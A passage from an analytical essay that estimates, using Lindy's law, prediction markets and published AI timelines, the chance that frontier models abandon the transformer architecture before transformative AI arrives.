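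Traders on Manifold have been less sure. They put Frankle's chance of winning at 56% in August 2025, when the market had 126 traders, and at 64% in April 2026. Only three more traders had joined by then, so the rise reflects very few new opinions. One trader who had bet against the transformer sold because they thought researchers were likely to drop architecture search in favour of better reinforcement learning.

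Metaculus forecasters gave a very different answer to nearly the same question. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), which uses the same date, 16 forecasters at first put the chance at 90%. By November 2025, 19 forecasters put it at 98%, according to Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020). That is 42 percentage points above Manifold's probability three months earlier, and no event in AI explains a gap that large.

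### What the transformer's age predicts

A different approach is to ignore the technology and ask how long such things usually last. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The essay is a reply to people who say that language models can never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work) and that AGI must therefore be far off. The argument runs as follows:

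1. AGI will very likely be a neural network, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Yann LeCun accepts deep learning and rejects language models as the route. Gary Marcus expects deep learning to need combining with something else. So the missing paradigm is about as big as the transformer or, at most, as deep learning.
2. The transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen. By Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which don't wear out tend to last about as long again as they already have, their successors should arrive in about nine and sixteen years.
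3. The possible waiting times are spread very unevenly, with a few extremely long ones. The date by which there is a 25% chance of a successor is therefore only three years away for the transformer and five for deep learning.
4. Easy discoveries run out, but fields also gain researchers, and the two effects usually cancel. AI research is growing unusually fast, so these dates are more likely to be too late than too early.
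5. A new paradigm would spread quickly. The transformer took five years to produce ChatGPT mainly because companies had to scale up, and they have now done that.
6. Companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, they will spend a few confused months trying out ideas they already have, and progress will resume from there.

Alexander concludes that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to feel safe. That seems right, since a 25% chance within three to five years is far from negligible. But whether frontier models will leave the transformer before AI transforms society is a separate question. The sixth premise supports Alexander's conclusion but counts against a change of architecture, because companies have little reason to leave the transformer if scaling keeps working.

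The percentages in the third premise follow from a simple assumption, that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the transformer's reign. If a fraction $f$ of the reign is over, its total length is $9/f$ years. It ends within $t$ years if $9/f<9+t$, which means $f>9/(9+t)$, and the probability of that is

$$P(\text{successor within } t)=1-\frac{9}{9+t}=\frac{t}{9+t}$$

This gives 25% for three years and 50% for nine.

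People also state Lindy's law in a slightly different way, and the difference matters. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long the detectable signals of alien technology might last, takes the law to be about the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[X-L\mid X\ge L]=aL$$

where $X$ is the total lifetime, $L$ the present age and $a$ a constant. The paper shows that this holds only if lifetimes follow a power law. For $a=1$, so that the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of a successor becomes

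$$1-\left(\frac{9}{9+t}\right)^2$$

which is 44% for three years and passes 50% before the fourth. So "nine more years" gives a 25% or a 44% chance of a change by late 2029, depending on whether nine is the median or the mean. Alexander's figures fit the median. On that version the mean is infinite, because a few paradigms last so long.

Alexander had applied the law to AI trends earlier that month in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. According to Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, the post lists forecasts that put the end of a trend too early, including official projections of birth rates and solar power. Alexander chose those examples because the forecasts were wrong. They are a fair warning against trusting anyone who claims to see the end of a trend coming, but they don't show that the lifetimes of neural-network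 architectures follow a power law, and there have been too few architectures to tell whether they do.

### The starting date, the comparison and the successor

The estimate depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Age | Change within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Attention in machine translation, 2014 | 12 | 14% | 29% | 45% |
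| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 25% | 45% | 63% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 33% | 56% | 71% |

The natural date for a question about transformer blocks is 2017. Someone who thinks the question is about replacing the large language model as a product could defend a later date, which would give a much higher chance of replacement.

The history of LSTMs can support a forecast that the transformer has a decade left or that it is overdue for replacement, depending on whether one counts from an architecture's invention or from when it took the lead. LSTMs date from 1997 and lost their lead to the transformer about twenty years later, which fits Frankle's "generation". But neural translation only took over from hand-designed systems around 2014, so LSTMs led that field for about three years.

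The formula can also be tested against past outcomes. Metaculus opened its question about transformer-derived models in July 2020, when the transformer was three years old, and set the date at December 2025. The formula would have given a 63% chance of a successor by then, but none took the lead. When Rush spoke to Potts in October 2022, it would have given Rush about a 45% chance of winning. The two periods overlap, so they amount to little more than one test, and an event with a 63% chance fails to happen more than a third of the time. Still, Rush's own pessimism did better than the formula. The formula erred in the other direction on the residual connection. In the autumn of 2025 it would have given only about a 5% chance of a change within six months, but DeepSeek V4 changed the connection in that time.

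The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a successor. Alexander's list of landmarks on the way to modern language models has two entries after the transformer: training on human feedback, in 2022, and long chains of thought, in 2024. Both changed what AI could do, and companies applied both to transformers. Alexander is estimating the arrival of something "as revolutionary as" the transformer, which could well be another way of training transformers. So a new paradigm is more likely than a new architecture, perhaps much more likely.

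Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer by the end of 2024* used a demanding definition of replacement. The successor had to do without self-attention entirely, show better scaling than transformers, and appear in several leading models. The question resolved no, and would resolve the same way today.

### Comparing the estimate with AI timelines

The remaining ingredient is when transformative AI arrives, since a new architecture in 2035 doesn't matter for this purpose if AI has transformed the economy by 2030. To take invented weights, suppose the chance is 40% that it arrives in two years, 35% in five and 25% in ten. The chance that a successor comes first is then

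$$0.40\times\frac{2}{11}+0.35\times\frac{5}{14}+0.25\times\frac{10}{19}\approx 33\%$$

Published timelines give a similar range. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). By August, the group had shortened its forecasts slightly again and become somewhat more confident in them, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

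In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one commenter gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, then on reflection moved it slightly later. Sam Altman was more definite in February, when he told students at Stanford that anyone then in the second year of a degree would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). For a four-year degree, that means about mid-2028.

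| Forecast | Milestone | Years from December 2026 | Chance of an earlier successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AGI, by mid-2028 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Kokotajlo, median | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Lifland, median | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | 3.5 | 28% |
| Commenter, median | Full automation of AI research, early 2031 | 4 | 31% |

These figures are somewhat low as estimates for transformative AI because they use only the median arrival time, and a successor would have plenty of time to appear if transformative AI took much longer. The commenter also gave a 25th percentile of mid-2028. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 1, 3, 7 or 20 years, the chance that a successor appears first rises from 31% to 37%. Those four times fit the commenter's median and 25th percentile but are otherwise assumed.

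AI could also automate a company's programmers years before it transforms society. One forecast discussed at Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, but in its central scenario, AI could take up to ten years after gaining that ability to actually do half of them. Anyone who dates the transformation by its effects on jobs should therefore expect it later, with more architectural change before it arrives.

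A deeper problem is that the calculation treats the two events as independent, and they aren't. If transformers can't produce transformative AI, some other design must come first by definition. Let $s$ be the chance that present designs are good enough, and $q$ the chance that companies replace them beforehand anyway. Then

$$P=(1-s)+s\,q$$

With $s$ at 80% and $q$ at 15%, this is 32%. With $s$ at 60%, it is 49%. Whether scaling is enough therefore matters more than which version of Lindy's law is used.

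### AI-run research speeds up both events

AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, which could lead to a new architecture sooner. If they make architecture research $k$ times as productive, $t$ calendar years produce as much of it as $kt$ years would without the speed-up, and the chance of a successor becomes $kt/(9+kt)$. A threefold speed-up raises the chance over five years from 36% to 63%.

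But the same systems would also bring transformative AI closer. If they cut that wait to a third as well, the two effects cancel and the chance goes back to 36%. Faster research makes a change before transformative AI more likely only if it speeds up the search for architectures more than other progress toward transformative AI. That could happen if the search is held back by a lack of good ideas, but it is less likely if the obstacle is the series of expensive training runs a company needs before it can trust a new design.

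Some delays won't shrink. Suppose it always takes a year to train and release a frontier model with a new design. If transformative AI is five years away, that leaves four years to find the design, and the chance of a change before transformative AI is 31%. If AI makes all the other work three times as fast, transformative AI arrives in 20 months. That leaves eight months to search at triple speed, equivalent to two years at the original speed, and the chance falls to 18%.

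Forecasters have usually allowed for AI's contribution to research in their published timelines. Putting their dates into the plain formula accounts for the shorter wait but not the faster search, so the figures in the table are too low for anyone who expects the search to speed up before those dates.

Frontier AI might also leave the transformer just after transformative AI arrives. One definition of transformative AI used in the forecasts of latent reasoning requires AI progress to become 30 times as fast. At that pace, nine years of research would take under four months. The first models to meet the definition could still be transformers and be succeeded by models with another architecture a few months later.

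### Who expects what

In March 2026, asked which undervalued area of AI might suddenly take off, Altman bet that there was another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as the transformer was over LSTMs, and suggested using AI to help find it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, read this as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that he knew how to build AGI.

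Altman said only that a better architecture probably exists, which is compatible with not needing one. In mid-2026, he said that "betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back by underestimating it*. As evidence, he cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. But he conceded that on very long tasks that need good judgement, language models "seem much worse than people".

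Marcus has held for years that scaling won't be enough. He and Alexander were already arguing about it in 2022, when Marcus answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so." His position has been hard to test because he gives no date and names no task that scaling alone will never manage. Marcus now counts Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun among those who no longer believe in pure scaling. That is a fair description of their views on pure scaling, but they disagree about what should come next.

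LeCun, who favours joint-embedding models, calls large language models a dead end. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* quotes Jerry Tworek as saying, on leaving OpenAI, that transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology that will do all of machine learning. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, for example in continual learning, memory or planning. But he rejects the idea that language models are a dead end and expects large foundation models to be a key part of the final system. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who trusts scaling, has made remarks similar to Altman's.

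None of these forecasters is neutral. Tworek and LeCun have founded companies to build something new, while Altman and Amodei need investors to keep paying for data centres. Their forecasts also differ less about the transformer than the slogans suggest. V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's approach, uses softmax attention in every layer. Tworek's company doesn't insist on discarding the transformer, and Hassabis describes additions to it. Altman comes closest to predicting a replacement, but he gives no date.

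Continual learning is the addition most likely to force a larger change. One commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay cites Steven Byrnes's view that a model trained by imitation can't later become one that keeps learning, because such a model has to learn continually from the start. Another replies that the real gap is the lack of an architecture that supports continual learning, and that big companies would find it a much more attractive goal if scaling began to fail.

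The second reader also raises a practical objection. Companies release a new model every few months, so a copy that had been learning at a customer's office would soon be out of date, and the customer would have to start again with the next version. This objection weakens if progress slows and each model stays in use longer. Demand for continual learning would then grow just when scaling had stopped providing easy gains.

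### Markets with few traders

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on when the transformer will be replaced, so this section relies on prediction markets, most of which are tiny. The table gives each market's price as the chance that the transformer is not replaced.

| Question | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer-like model leads on January 1, 2027 (Manifold) | 129 | 64% |
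| Transformers lead on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus) | 19 | 98% |
| The best public model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like (Manifold) | 10 | 63% |
| Transformers stay dominant in deep learning until 2028 (Manifold) | 6 | 85% |
| Transformers suffice for AGI, or remain key to it (Manifold) | 9 | 57% |

The third and fourth rows cover the same period but differ by 22 points, partly because the questions have different terms. In *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, the result depends on a single model, and one person decides which model is best. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* requires transformers to lose most of four large fields, including computer vision, which takes much longer. With six and ten traders, the difference could also be due to chance. In April 2026, the second market gave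 a 15% chance of a loss of dominance, which is almost exactly what the Lindy formula gives for the same period, but this is probably a coincidence.

The last row combines two of a market's four answers. In May 2026, traders gave 7% to transformers simply scaling best, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to a different kind of large foundation model, such as Mamba or diffusion, and 38% to a complete change of paradigm. They had bet only 127 units of play money, so a single trader could have moved these numbers a long way.

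Manifold also had a market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, which stood at 51% in February 2026. The market's definition of a transformer excludes hybrids that consist mostly of state-space layers, so some of the remaining 49% covers models that would still count as transformers under the broad reading.

Together, the longer-range markets imply about a 40% to 50% chance of a break before AGI, above the formula's 33%. They deserve little weight. At most, they show that traders who look at the technology think a break is possible but not close to certain, which the formula also implies without using any information about the technology.

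### Invention, adoption and the two readings

Alexander applies Lindy's law to when somebody will invent a successor to the transformer. For the safety of frontier models, the important date is when a leading company releases one, and the delay between invention and release varies widely. It was nine months for Moonshot's recurrent layers and about two years for hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream and were released in DeepSeek V4. Looped transformers date from 2018 and apparently first appeared in a frontier model eight years later, with Astra.

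Alexander expects fast adoption because the computing power is already there. The hardware does exist, but a company also has to believe in a design before using it for a frontier training run. One trader on *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* bet on the transformer for this reason and would have been surprised if a laboratory had spent so much on a new architecture. The 33% from the weighted example falls to 27% if adoption takes one year and to 21% if it takes two, because with a two-year delay a successor invented tomorrow would be too late for the shortest timeline.

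The opposite correction may also be needed, because the transformer's eventual successor may already exist in an obscure paper. Recurrent layers, looping and text diffusion were all around for years before large models used them. If the successor does already exist, the only wait left is for its adoption. Alexander similarly imagines companies responding to a crisis by trying the proposals they already have.

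On the strict reading, much of this forecasting is out of date, because Kimi K3 and several Qwen models do not count as transformers. If the report about Astra is right, the change had reached one of the world's best models by September 2026, much earlier than a 25% chance within three years would suggest. It is unclear how many other leading companies have made a similar change without announcing it.

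The Lindy arithmetic properly applies to the broad reading. No leading model is known to have given up the residual stream or dropped softmax attention altogether. The partial changes make such a break less urgent for the companies, because each one fixes some weakness that might otherwise have driven them to a new design. They also give engineers practice with models that rely less and less on softmax attention. A company whose model already has 69 recurrent layers and 24 softmax layers could remove the remaining softmax layers in stages, testing each step, and might leave the transformer without making the single risky bet that Rush thought would stop it.
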